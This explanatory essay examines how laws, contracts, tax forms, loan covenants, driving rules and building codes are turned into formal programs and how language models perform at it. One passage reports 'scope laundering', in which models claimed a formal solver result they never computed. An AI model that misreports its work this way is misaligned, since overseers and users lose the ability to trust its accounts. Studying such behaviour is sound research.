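A robot's grid is artificial, so Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, provide a more realistic test. They used ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement about it, and a label records whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues replaced them with labels based on strict logic. If P is the passage and H the statement, then

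- P entails H if P and not-H cannot both be true;
- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true;
- every other case is neutral.

One passage covers all information, however the parties disclose or record it. Wang and colleagues label as neutral the statement that confidential information may include something said aloud, because the inference needs the unstated assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing information. Most readers would probably say the statement follows from the passage.

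Under the strict definitions, 71 examples changed from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral. Only 18 changed from neutral to entailed or contradicted, and two switched between entailed and contradicted. Wang and colleagues write that they relabelled 400 examples, but their table lists 153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral, which adds up to 500. The figure of 500 is probably correct. They later brought the dataset to 610 by adding only entailed and contradicted examples, and they report that always answering "neutral" would be right 48 percent of the time, which matches 295 out of 610.

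With 500 as the denominator, about 22 percent of the labels changed. The totals imply that 276 examples originally had a definite answer and that 89 of them, almost a third, became neutral. A formal version containing only what the contract states would therefore not support many of the conclusions people draw from it. A formaliser can restore those conclusions by adding assumptions, but the contract doesn't list which assumptions are acceptable. People can also disagree when applying strict logic. Two annotators gave the same label to 81 percent of examples, and they mostly disagreed over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. A logician settled those cases.

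Wang and colleagues then had five language models label the examples in several ways. In one, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the passage and statement into logic, and the researchers ran a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. In a third, the model had the same formulas and was told to run the solver, but the researchers took the model's own report as the answer. The table shows how often each method matched the strict labels.

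| Model | Direct answer | Model's report on the formulas | Solver's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver did worse than the models' reports in every row, even though the labels were based on strict logic. It can use only what the translation contains, so it answers "neutral" whenever the model leaves out a necessary link. Some translations also never ran. For DeepSeek, 23.6 percent of the programs were still unusable after three repair attempts. Excluding those raises the solver's accuracy to about 59 percent, which is still lower than the accuracy of DeepSeek's reports.

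The result for Claude, the strongest model tested, is less certain. The solver's reported accuracy of 74.5 percent implies errors in 25.5 percent of cases, but the paper's breakdown of those errors adds up to only 12.0 percent. If the breakdown is right, the solver scored 88 percent and beat the model.

The models scored higher, but they also gave misleading accounts of where their answers came from. They often reported that a passage entailed or contradicted a statement when the solver, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because the model presents an informal judgement as a formal result that it did not compute. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, or 28.6 percent for Qwen when its invalid programs are excluded. Comparing the two answers misses cases in which a model skipped the computation but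 happened to agree with the solver. Developers who want to train on formal checks therefore have to run the solver separately and base the reward on its output, not on the model's account of it.

Translation can add content as well as lose it. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request included permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the passage. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a "neutral" answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The lawyer would review far less text but would still decide what the contract implies.

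### Could a system learn to fill gaps as courts do?

Judges face these problems constantly and have established methods for resolving them. Textualists look to the ordinary meaning of the words, and purposivists ask what the rule was meant to achieve. Courts in common-law countries also follow precedent. If these methods are principled, a system might learn them, and then the formal text would not need to contain every answer.

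Heydari and Leowald make this argument using the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation. A later court must ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger, and must allow a child's tricycle, which doesn't. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way. Its ruling will bind later courts. As rulings accumulate, more cases have a fixed answer that a program could check.

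New rulings do narrow the penumbra, but they can also reopen questions that seemed settled. Heydari and Leowald mention a case about whether a dredge, a floating platform for digging underwater, was legally a "vessel". An appeals court treated an earlier ruling on a similar platform as having settled that it wasn't. The Supreme Court then held that it was. A system that had learned the precedents perfectly would have been wrong. The rulings that narrow the penumbra also come from human judges, so this route to a complete specification depends on people continuing to decide the hard cases.

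For questions that remain open, Heydari and Leowald promise only to check the structure of the argument. When US courts ask whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, they consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The proposed verifier would confirm that an analysis covers all five in the right order, but a language model would supply the judgement on each. Two complete analyses with opposite conclusions could both pass. Heydari and Leowald accept that their design can't guarantee these judgements, and they have not yet tested it against other systems. For calculations such as deadlines and tax, they promise a proof that the answer follows from the formalised rules. The expressible premise is plausible for those parts of the law, provided somebody has checked the translation.

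There is better evidence that models can learn to fill gaps in contracts. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts and asked people and models to work out what it provided. In one, a musician cancelled a show after an injury, and the question was whether his booking agency kept its commission. The hidden clause let the agency keep it unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Laypeople chose the right answer from four options 55 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the 48 lawyers and judges and 88 percent for the models. The models also did well on another 119 contracts.

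Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60 percent. For a bottle contract, the models correctly answered in 84 runs that the manufacturer could demand payment for unwanted stock, but in none of those runs did they identify the price set in the hidden clause. The hidden terms had also all been written by someone. Arbel and Hoffman think the results probably extend to terms that the parties might have written but didn't, which is reasonable for routine omissions. It is much less clear that they extend to a case like the burnt music hall, where the parties may have had no shared intention for a model to infer.

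Posner and Saran's results look even stronger. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers had marked as correct, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. But for South Dakota's standard, the designers assumed that the correct choice was always the law of the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran doubt this, because the standard also directs courts to consider where the accident happened and where the relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law after noting that the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment had all taken place there. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been lawful uses of discretion.

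A perfect score on a legal standard can be weak evidence that a model applied it. GPT-4.1, an older model, matched the designers' answer every time under South Dakota's standard but never under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have favoured the state where both people lived, whatever the law required.

### Choosing a method and a jurisdiction

The methods also disagree with one another. On a plain textual reading, the ambulance in the park is a vehicle, so the ban applies. A purposivist would probably let it in, because the ban exists to protect people in the park. Horty's account of precedent leaves the court free to decide either way. Many textualists would avoid the harsh result through the absurdity doctrine, which lets courts set aside an application that no reasonable person could support, but someone still has to decide what is absurd.

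He and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five language models judged whether chatbot responses from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers then told every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as a narrow reading that resembles textualism or a broad one that resembles purposivism. This generally reduced disagreement, though some methods worked for one rule and not another. These rules are vaguer than most statutes, so the models would probably disagree less often about tax law.

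Agreement between judges is useful for training, because a reward that depends on which model is judging is mostly noise. But judges who share a method can still agree on a wrong answer. Narrow and broad readings sometimes led to opposite verdicts on the same response, and making every judge read narrowly would settle those cases in favour of the narrow reading, whether or not it was correct.

A developer also can't just adopt the method that lawyers use, because legal systems differ. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) describes four kinds of argument in German law, based on a provision's wording, its place in the wider legal system, its history and its objective purpose. The US has a long-running dispute over whether judges should look beyond a law's wording to its purpose, which is also a dispute about how much power judges should have. More data about past decisions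 can show which method courts have used, but not which one they should use.

Leaving the method unstated is also a problem, because without an agreed account of how the rules interact, a developer can't tell which of two conflicting verdicts to reward. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a chatbot response that called melatonin generally safe for 10-year-olds and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but when it judged the same response against the whole set of rules, it found no violations. Lawyers sometimes read one rule in the light of others, so the second verdict could be a legitimate interpretation or a mistake.

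Someone also has to choose whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where an AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where its actions affect people. For a tax preparer with a client in one country, existing law will usually settle the matter. But for a system that advises on international sanctions, one country may forbid a payment that another allows. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose the jurisdiction.

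## What automated compliance systems have achieved

People have been turning statutes into computer programs for more than forty years, despite these difficulties. In 1983 a group of British researchers encoded much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which sets out who is a British citizen. As Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain, they wrote each provision as a conclusion followed by its conditions. In simplified form, the first clause became

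x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK after the act took effect, and a parent of x was then a citizen or settled in the UK

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" describes how researchers encoded the 1981 act as a computer program. They chose the act partly because courts had not yet ruled on it, so there was no case law to encode. They found less ambiguity than they expected, but still had to make choices. For example, the act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", but does not say when the child becomes a citizen. The researchers used the date the child was found, since the date of birth may be unknown. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, points out that the program also treats anything it cannot prove as false.

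The act does not define some of its conditions, such as "good character". The program assumed that a person met them and qualified its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

### Catala and French benefits

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) created Catala, the language that Heydari and Leowald build on, starting from the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky's insight into the logical structure of statutes. In their paper *Catala*, they describe how French agencies usually build software that implements statutes. Lawyers write a plain-language specification, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. The specification is frequently unclear, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In Catala, each passage of law sits beside its code, and a lawyer and a programmer work through the two together.

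Researchers used Catala to encode French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. It agreed with the official online simulator wherever they could compare the two. But when they inspected the simulator's source code, they found that it applied a cap on household income to families with one child in France's overseas territories, who are exempt from it. The simulator's developers have since corrected the error.

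Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could check the code by reading it. They gave 18 French law students a short introduction and part of the US tax code in Catala, in which they had deliberately reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of them noticed the mistake. The researchers call this very encouraging after two hours of instruction, but the other five were willing to approve a wrong rule.

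A later project re-encoded French housing benefits, which an agency already calculates with a system called CRISTAL. Most earlier projects had encoded laws that no agency was yet applying automatically, according to *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023). The researchers could not see CRISTAL's source code, so they rebuilt the calculation from the law and interviewed the officials who had drafted it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that developers had made three kinds of unnoticed choice, which it calls imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

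Encoding law by hand is slow. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and each section takes hours. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) therefore tested whether language models could write Catala, using 591 provisions that people had already encoded. It scored the models mainly on how closely their code resembled the human version. One of its examples suggests this is a weak test. The human code for a housing benefit applies a figure until the end of September 2023, while the model's almost identical code applies it until the end of December, three months too long.

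### Turning tax forms into programs

Han and colleagues tested their code by running it. In their system, Law&Order, a language model compares the program's results with human-written tax returns and repairs the program one cell at a time. Some amounts depend on a chain of 30 earlier steps, so a wrong refund alone doesn't show where the error occurred, but comparing the cells in order does.

The finished program covers 26 federal and state forms and has more than 10,000 lines. It is written in Lean, a language people can also use to prove facts about programs. The table shows the share of returns for tax year 2025 that each method got entirely right. In the second column, the model filled in the return itself, with access to web search. In the others, it wrote a program. "Self-debugging" is an older method in which the model sees how its program failed and revises the whole program.

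| Model | No program, with web search | First draft of program | After self-debugging | After Law&Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | 27.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
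| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Han and colleagues emphasise GPT-6's improvement from 66 to 100 percent. Most of that gain came from writing a program, since the first draft already scored 95 percent. Self-debugging also reached 100 percent. With GPT-5.5, their method did much better than self-debugging, but it did worse with both Claude models and Kimi K3. They suggest that developers may have optimised the Claude models for self-debugging.

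The rows also seem to cover different numbers of returns. Han and colleagues say the test set has 51 returns, but 66 percent of 51 is not a whole number. Every score without a program is a multiple of 2 percent, which fits 50 returns, and every score with a program is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which fits 40. If so, GPT-6 got 33 of 50 returns right by itself and 38 of 40 with its first program, and the repairs fixed two returns. If the ten missing returns were harder than average, the comparison overstates the programs' advantage.

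Only the results for tax year 2024 are consistent with a test set of 51 returns. For that year, GPT-6's first draft got every return right, so Law&Order could not improve it, and self-debugging lowered the score to 86.3 percent. The order of the methods reversed for GPT-5.5, which scored 72.5 percent with self-debugging and 35.3 percent with Law&Order. It had failed to write a correct function for the refund line, so every return with a refund was wrong. The evidence that current models can encode tax forms is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of correcting their mistakes.

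### What counts as a correct return

*TaxCalcBench* tests programs on tax returns for invented taxpayers. The software company Column Tax supplied the returns, and the benchmark treats the company's calculation engine as 100 percent correct. A perfect score therefore means that a program agrees with professionals' reading of the law on those returns.

The program may still be wrong for some taxpayers. The returns used for repairs, at most two per form, covered only 44 percent of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take depending on the taxpayer's circumstances), and the test returns covered 73 percent.

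To look for errors that tests would miss, Han and colleagues randomly picked 50 cells from programs by Claude Opus 5.5. For each cell, an AI agent tried to prove that the function always gave the same result as a reference version, or to find an input for which it didn't. The agent proved 43 of the 50 equivalent. Six of the others were mistakes by Opus. In a Virginia form, for example, the function left the colon out of the input label "SpouseDOB:", so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. In the last case, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers, where the tax instructions specify $200,000.

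The test may also have been slightly easier than it looks. The model never saw the test returns, but its instructions for repairing code included the fact that the reference programs round to whole dollars on *TaxCalcBench* inputs and often keep the cents elsewhere. This probably had little effect, because more lenient scoring hardly changed the programs' results.

A greater limitation is that forms are much easier to encode than statutes. IRS staff have already interpreted the law, collected each year's changes in one document and divided the calculation into steps for ordinary taxpayers. Han and colleagues chose forms for these reasons, and they acknowledge that forms have less legal authority than statutes. Their results support the expressible premise for the last stage of translation, after people have settled what the law means.

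### The smallest change that would make a company compliant

Financial regulators publish their enforcement decisions, though not usually worked examples like tax returns. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) used 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. A language model translated the relevant laws and the facts of each case into formulas for a solver, which looked for the smallest change to the facts that would have avoided the penalty.

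In one case, an insurer's own capital was 111 percent of its risk-based capital. Taiwanese law sorts insurers into four levels by this ratio, and a ratio from 50 to 150 percent puts a company in level 3. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver has to satisfy every law but may change facts, and it minimises

Σ w_i λ_i

where λ_i is 1 if fact i changes and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight of that fact, normally 1. It found that changing one fact would be enough, namely that the insurer had carried out its plan.

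That answer is less reliable than it sounds. In the encoded law, a level 3 insurer must also take two other measures, labelled "person removed" and "asset approved". The case description doesn't mention either, and the system lets the solver choose any value for omitted facts, so the solver could assume that the insurer had taken both. The "smallest" change is also the one that alters the fewest facts, regardless of cost. Raising the insurer's own capital by slightly more than 80 percent is also a single change, and it would put the insurer in level 1, where no penalty applies.

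Reviewers judged the model's first attempt at the formulas correct in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2 percent). But the regulator had penalised the company in every case, and the system had this information. If the solver found no violation, the model rewrote the formulas until the solver found one. The study therefore can't show whether the system would clear a company that had followed the law.

Hsia and colleagues also report that the solver was 100 percent accurate at deciding whether a case could be made compliant, compared with 33.3 percent for the language model alone. The solver's own answers served as the correct ones, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The language model answered that there was no lawful solution in 50 of the 63 cases that had one. Language models may be useful for translating rules but poor at searching for ways to satisfy them.

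### Two answers to one tax question

A solver can also reveal that a law gives two answers. US tax law lets a married couple exclude up to $500,000 of the gain on their home from tax if they meet certain conditions. If they don't, the limit is the sum of what each spouse could exclude alone, up to $250,000 each. People who sell early for reasons such as a new job get a reduced limit, based on whichever of the two limits "is applicable". The law doesn't specify which one applies when only one spouse fully qualifies.

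Suppose a man has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell a year later because her job has moved. He qualifies for the full $250,000 exclusion. She has lived there for one of the required two years, so she qualifies for half, and together they can exclude $375,000. On the other reading, they can exclude $500,000.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) tested whether language models could find this problem, which Lawsky had already identified. GPT-4o, now an old model, found it only when the prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase. Its translation of the law into code did not help, because the code contained only one of the two readings. GPT-5 then compared that code with models Lawsky had built, which exposed the missing reading and three other errors.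 After the researchers corrected these errors, the program reproduced the conflict and could search for other couples it would affect.

A person found the conflict, and the program worked out its consequences. That could still be valuable before a bill passes, as Yadamsuren and colleagues suggest, because drafters could see which families an unclear phrase would affect and by how much. In this case, an IRS regulation already says that the two spouses' limits are added together, so a developer would have to encode the regulation as well as the statute to get a single answer.

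### Teaching small models to write loan rules

In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a solver to train the translator itself. Their rules are loan covenants, financial conditions that a borrower must keep meeting. One typical covenant caps total debt at three times annual earnings. A company with $290 million of debt and $100 million of earnings complies. It could borrow another $10 million, or its earnings could fall by 3.3 percent, before it breached the covenant. Lenders have to recalculate these figures every quarter, often from confidential data that they don't want to send to an outside company's model.

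The researchers first had a larger model translate 1,000 covenants into formulas. After automatic checks, 789 remained, and a small model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate them. It then practised on other covenants, for which it had no formulas to copy. The reward came from testing each formula just inside, at and just outside the limit stated in the covenant. For the cap of three times earnings, a borrower at 2.94 or 3.00 must be able to comply and one at 3.06 must be in breach. The reward for a valid formula is

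0.3 + 0.7 × (share of tests passed)

and an invalid formula earns nothing. A formula that wrongly requires the ratio to be below 3 fails only the test at exactly 3.00, so it earns about 0.77.

On 143 covenants from companies that did not appear in training, the small model's accuracy was 85.8 percent after imitation and 94.8 percent after practice with the solver. Without training, the same model scored 64.8 percent when it answered the questions directly. The best open model that answered directly was almost four times as large and scored 88.8 percent. Training that rewarded formulas another language model judged correct reached only 91.4 percent accuracy, probably because such a judge can overlook a slightly wrong limit. A pass-or-fail reward from the solver worked as well as partial credit, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiments with proofs.

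The reward had to cover everything that mattered. An earlier version neither checked that a formula used the required inputs nor fixed the reporting date during the tests. The model trained with it left the date out of 48 of the 143 formulas, although some covenants change over time.

A lender won't have a correct formula to compare with, so Hall and Eiers train two models separately and use a formula only if the solver proves that both models' versions are equivalent. Two versions of the small model agreed on 132 of the 143 covenants. On those, their answers were 98.4 percent correct, compared with 38.4 percent on the other 11, which would go to an analyst. But the models can share a mistake, and 19 of the 132 formulas they agreed on differed from the reference, mostly by applying a limit too early.

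Lenders could also use the formulas to check a stronger model's work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of the questions correctly. The formulas flagged 95.6 percent of its wrong answers and 5.7 percent of its right ones. At those rates, an analyst would review about 84 of every 1,000 answers, including about 29 of the 30 wrong ones and about 55 right ones.

As with the tax forms, the results depend on what counted as correct. The reference formulas came from two language models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than from lawyers or bankers. Hall and Eiers kept only the covenants on which the models agreed, which favours simple ones. The test also supplies a single figure for each defined term. In real loan agreements, lenders and borrowers negotiate over which costs to leave out when calculating earnings, and the formula takes the outcome of that negotiation as given.

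### Robodebt

Mistakes like these do far more harm when a government acts on them. Until 2019, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the government had employers' reports of annual income. It divided each annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

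Suppose a woman has no income for 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates her entitlement as A$150. It then bills her for the other A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

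The program's arithmetic was correct and it applied its rule consistently, but the rule did not match the law. In November 2019, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared that a debt calculated from averaged income was invalid. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people are due compensation, and the government plans to exempt the payments from tax and income tests.

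A verifier whose specification included the averaging rule would have approved every one of these debts. Comparing the program's results with cases worked out by hand would have exposed the error, but only if some of those cases involved irregular earnings. Encoding the actual law would not have been enough to run the scheme either, because the government often didn't know what people had earned in each fortnight. Hall and Eiers' system returns "undetermined" when missing figures could change the result. The government's data could support only that answer for many of the people who received demands.

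### Arithmetic, conditions and judgements

These systems do best on arithmetic. Once a formula is right, a solver or an ordinary program can apply it to any number of cases without error, which language models still can't do reliably. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly calculated how far a borrower's earnings could fall 34.1 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 95.0 percent of the time when it wrote a formula first. An exact calculation can still hide a legal choice, such as whether one month after 31 January means the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) adds a check to Catala that can prove whether this choice would affect a program's result.

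Conditions and exceptions are harder, mostly because all of them have to be found and tested. Hall and Eiers' model scored 96.3 percent on simple covenants and 88.8 percent on those with schedules or special conditions. Of 397 formulas that answered every test question correctly, 50 were still wrong for some borrower. Of those 50, 47 applied a covenant before it took effect, a case no test question covered, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. *CUTECat* (2024) offers a better approach for Catala programs, by working out which inputs lead the program down each path and generating a test for each path.

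None of these systems tried to make the evaluations that some rules call for, so there is no success rate to report for those rules. The nationality program assumed that everyone was of good character. The Taiwanese formulas record whether an insurer submitted an improvement plan and carried it out, but someone has to decide whether what the insurer did was good enough to count. A specialist AI trained on such a program would learn nothing about how to make that decision.

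## Engineering standards and the judgement built into them

Engineering standards mostly deal with things people can measure, such as loads, distances and temperatures, rather than unmeasurable qualities such as good character. They should therefore be a favourable test of the correctness premise, which is that outputs that satisfy the rules also achieve the rules' purpose. But a committee has to decide how much safety is enough before it can set a number.

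### What goes into a standard

Suppose a committee is writing a rule for steel rods that must each hold 100,000 newtons, about the weight of ten tonnes. The relationship between load, strength and thickness comes from physics, and the strength comes from test data. If sample rods break at 400 newtons per square millimetre on average, a rod with a cross-section of 250 mm² would fail about half the time. The committee uses a lower strength, say 350, which 95 percent of the samples exceed, and divides it by a safety factor of 1.4 to allow for corrosion, bad welds and unexpectedly heavy loads. The result is 250 newtons per square millimetre, so the rod needs a cross-section of 400 mm².

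The 95 percent and the 1.4 come from the committee's judgement about how many failures to accept and how much extra steel to make builders buy, not from physics.

The committee could publish a prescriptive rule, which specifies the solution, such as a steel rod with a cross-section of at least 400 mm². Or it could publish a performance rule, which specifies the result, such as holding 100,000 newtons with the agreed margin. An inspector can check the prescriptive rule with a measuring tool, but it forbids a thinner rod made of a stronger alloy and allows a thick one made of poor steel. The performance rule is closer to the intent, but checking it takes a test or a calculation that somebody has to trust. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu et al., 2025) cites earlier research which found that people often have to encode performance rules by hand.

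A performance rule can still be measurable. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of five apartment buildings in Sydney, where design standards were measurable, with five in Melbourne, where planners had more discretion. The comparison suggested that measurable standards gave residents more consistent daylight, storage and use of space. This is some evidence that writing a standard down helps, though the sample is small.

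### A formula for following distance

A driving system needs a rule for how closely it may follow the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS is an attempt to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. The minimum safe gap is

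d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap therefore has to be at least 56.5 metres.

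If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 36.3 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many cars one lane could carry per hour if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m | about 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | about 1,740 |
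| Response time is half a second | 40.4 m | about 1,590 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m | about 830 |

The formula is exact in every row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion along the road.

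But the proof holds for any values of the parameters, so it can't show which ones to use. A cautious value of b_max covers more of what real cars do but also lengthens every gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values. They also rule out perfect safety as a goal, because a car on a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it and can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

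The level of acceptable risk is a similar judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour. They assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, a target inspired by airbags and aviation standards. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, meeting this target would reduce fatal accidents from about one a day to one every thousand days. The target may be sensible, but it is a claim about people's preferences because it estimates how much risk they will tolerate.

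RSS thus moves the choice between caution and traffic flow from passengers comparing rides to whoever sets the parameters. That may well be an improvement, because a passenger in a hurry has little reason to consider the people in other cars.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Most traffic rules are about more than one distance. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Each rule has the form

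always (premise ⇒ conclusion)

and exceptions become part of the premise. For example, drivers must not pass on the right unless traffic is dense or they are in certain special lanes. The researchers formalised six rules, on passing on the right, changing lanes, speed when overtaking, following distance, being overtaken and merging. They left right of way and the choice of lane for later.

Writing the traffic rules in logic was easier than choosing the numbers they needed. German law requires an overtaking driver to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so the researchers used that for cars too. They found no usable figure for dense traffic and defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The law also forbids a driver who is being overtaken from speeding up, which they interpreted as accelerating at more than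 0.5 m/s² with the other car within 3 metres.

One conflict was in the law itself. When a lane ends, the zip rule requires drivers in the next lane to let cars in one at a time, alternating with their own. But traffic on the main carriageway also has right of way, and the law doesn't make the zip rule an exception. Courts often divide the blame when cars collide in this situation. A developer who ranked one rule above the other would settle a question the legislature left open.

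Esterle and colleagues then checked recordings of human drivers at a German and a Chinese merging site. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 percent of the time in Germany and 4 percent in China. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. Only about 1 percent of the German vehicles and just over 2 percent of the Chinese ones broke the zip rule.

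These figures depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the drivers. Esterle and colleagues found far more unsafe gaps than an earlier study had, and they attribute the difference to allowing one second for a driver to react. At 20 m/s, that second adds 20 metres to the required gap. They had not yet worked out which violations were false alarms, or asked lawyers to check their reading of the law.

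*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in Waymo's motion data also frequently broke the speed limit, and concluded that autonomous vehicles need knowledge of how people drive as well as static rules. That conclusion is reasonable for predicting what other cars will do, but common behaviour is weak evidence of what a car should do. If a quarter of lane changes break the formal rule, the drivers may be careless or the rule may be too strict, and we can't tell which by counting violations.

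### Checking buildings against the code

Building codes are a better test of automation because designers increasingly submit digital models in which every wall, door and parking bay is a labelled object. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan et al., 2026), a study from a Singapore government agency, had language models write programs to check ten requirements from real codes. For each requirement, experts wrote out the logic in plain language and labelled the parts of two building models. The AI system wrote a program, compared the program's results with the experts' labels on one building, and revised the program up to 30 times. The researchers then tested the program on the other building.

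They scored the share of labels where the program and the experts agreed, and counted any part the program missed as an error. A program that labels three parking bays correctly and misses a fourth scores 75 percent. Four language models averaged 46.8 percent when they wrote programs from the requirement alone and 85.0 percent with the full system. The best, GPT-5.5, reached 97.6 percent at an average cost of $4.59 per requirement. A model small enough to run on one local machine reached only 55.6 percent.

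The scores may be slightly too high because they are for the program from each run that agreed most with the experts on the test building. A real user would have no test labels for choosing that program. The measure also counts passing a dangerous design as no worse than failing a safe one. The cost leaves out the experts, who had already removed most of the ambiguity from the rules.

Even so, some ambiguity remained. One rule requires parking bays to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. A program could read the width from the bay's data, which may be out of date. It could draw the smallest rectangle around the bay, but that gives the wrong answer for a slanted bay. Anand and colleagues compare four methods, and none works when a column sticks into the bay, though a driver would see at once that the car won't fit. They note that the experts who understand the rule's purpose often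 can't read the geometry code, while the programmers who can read it may not know what the rule is for.

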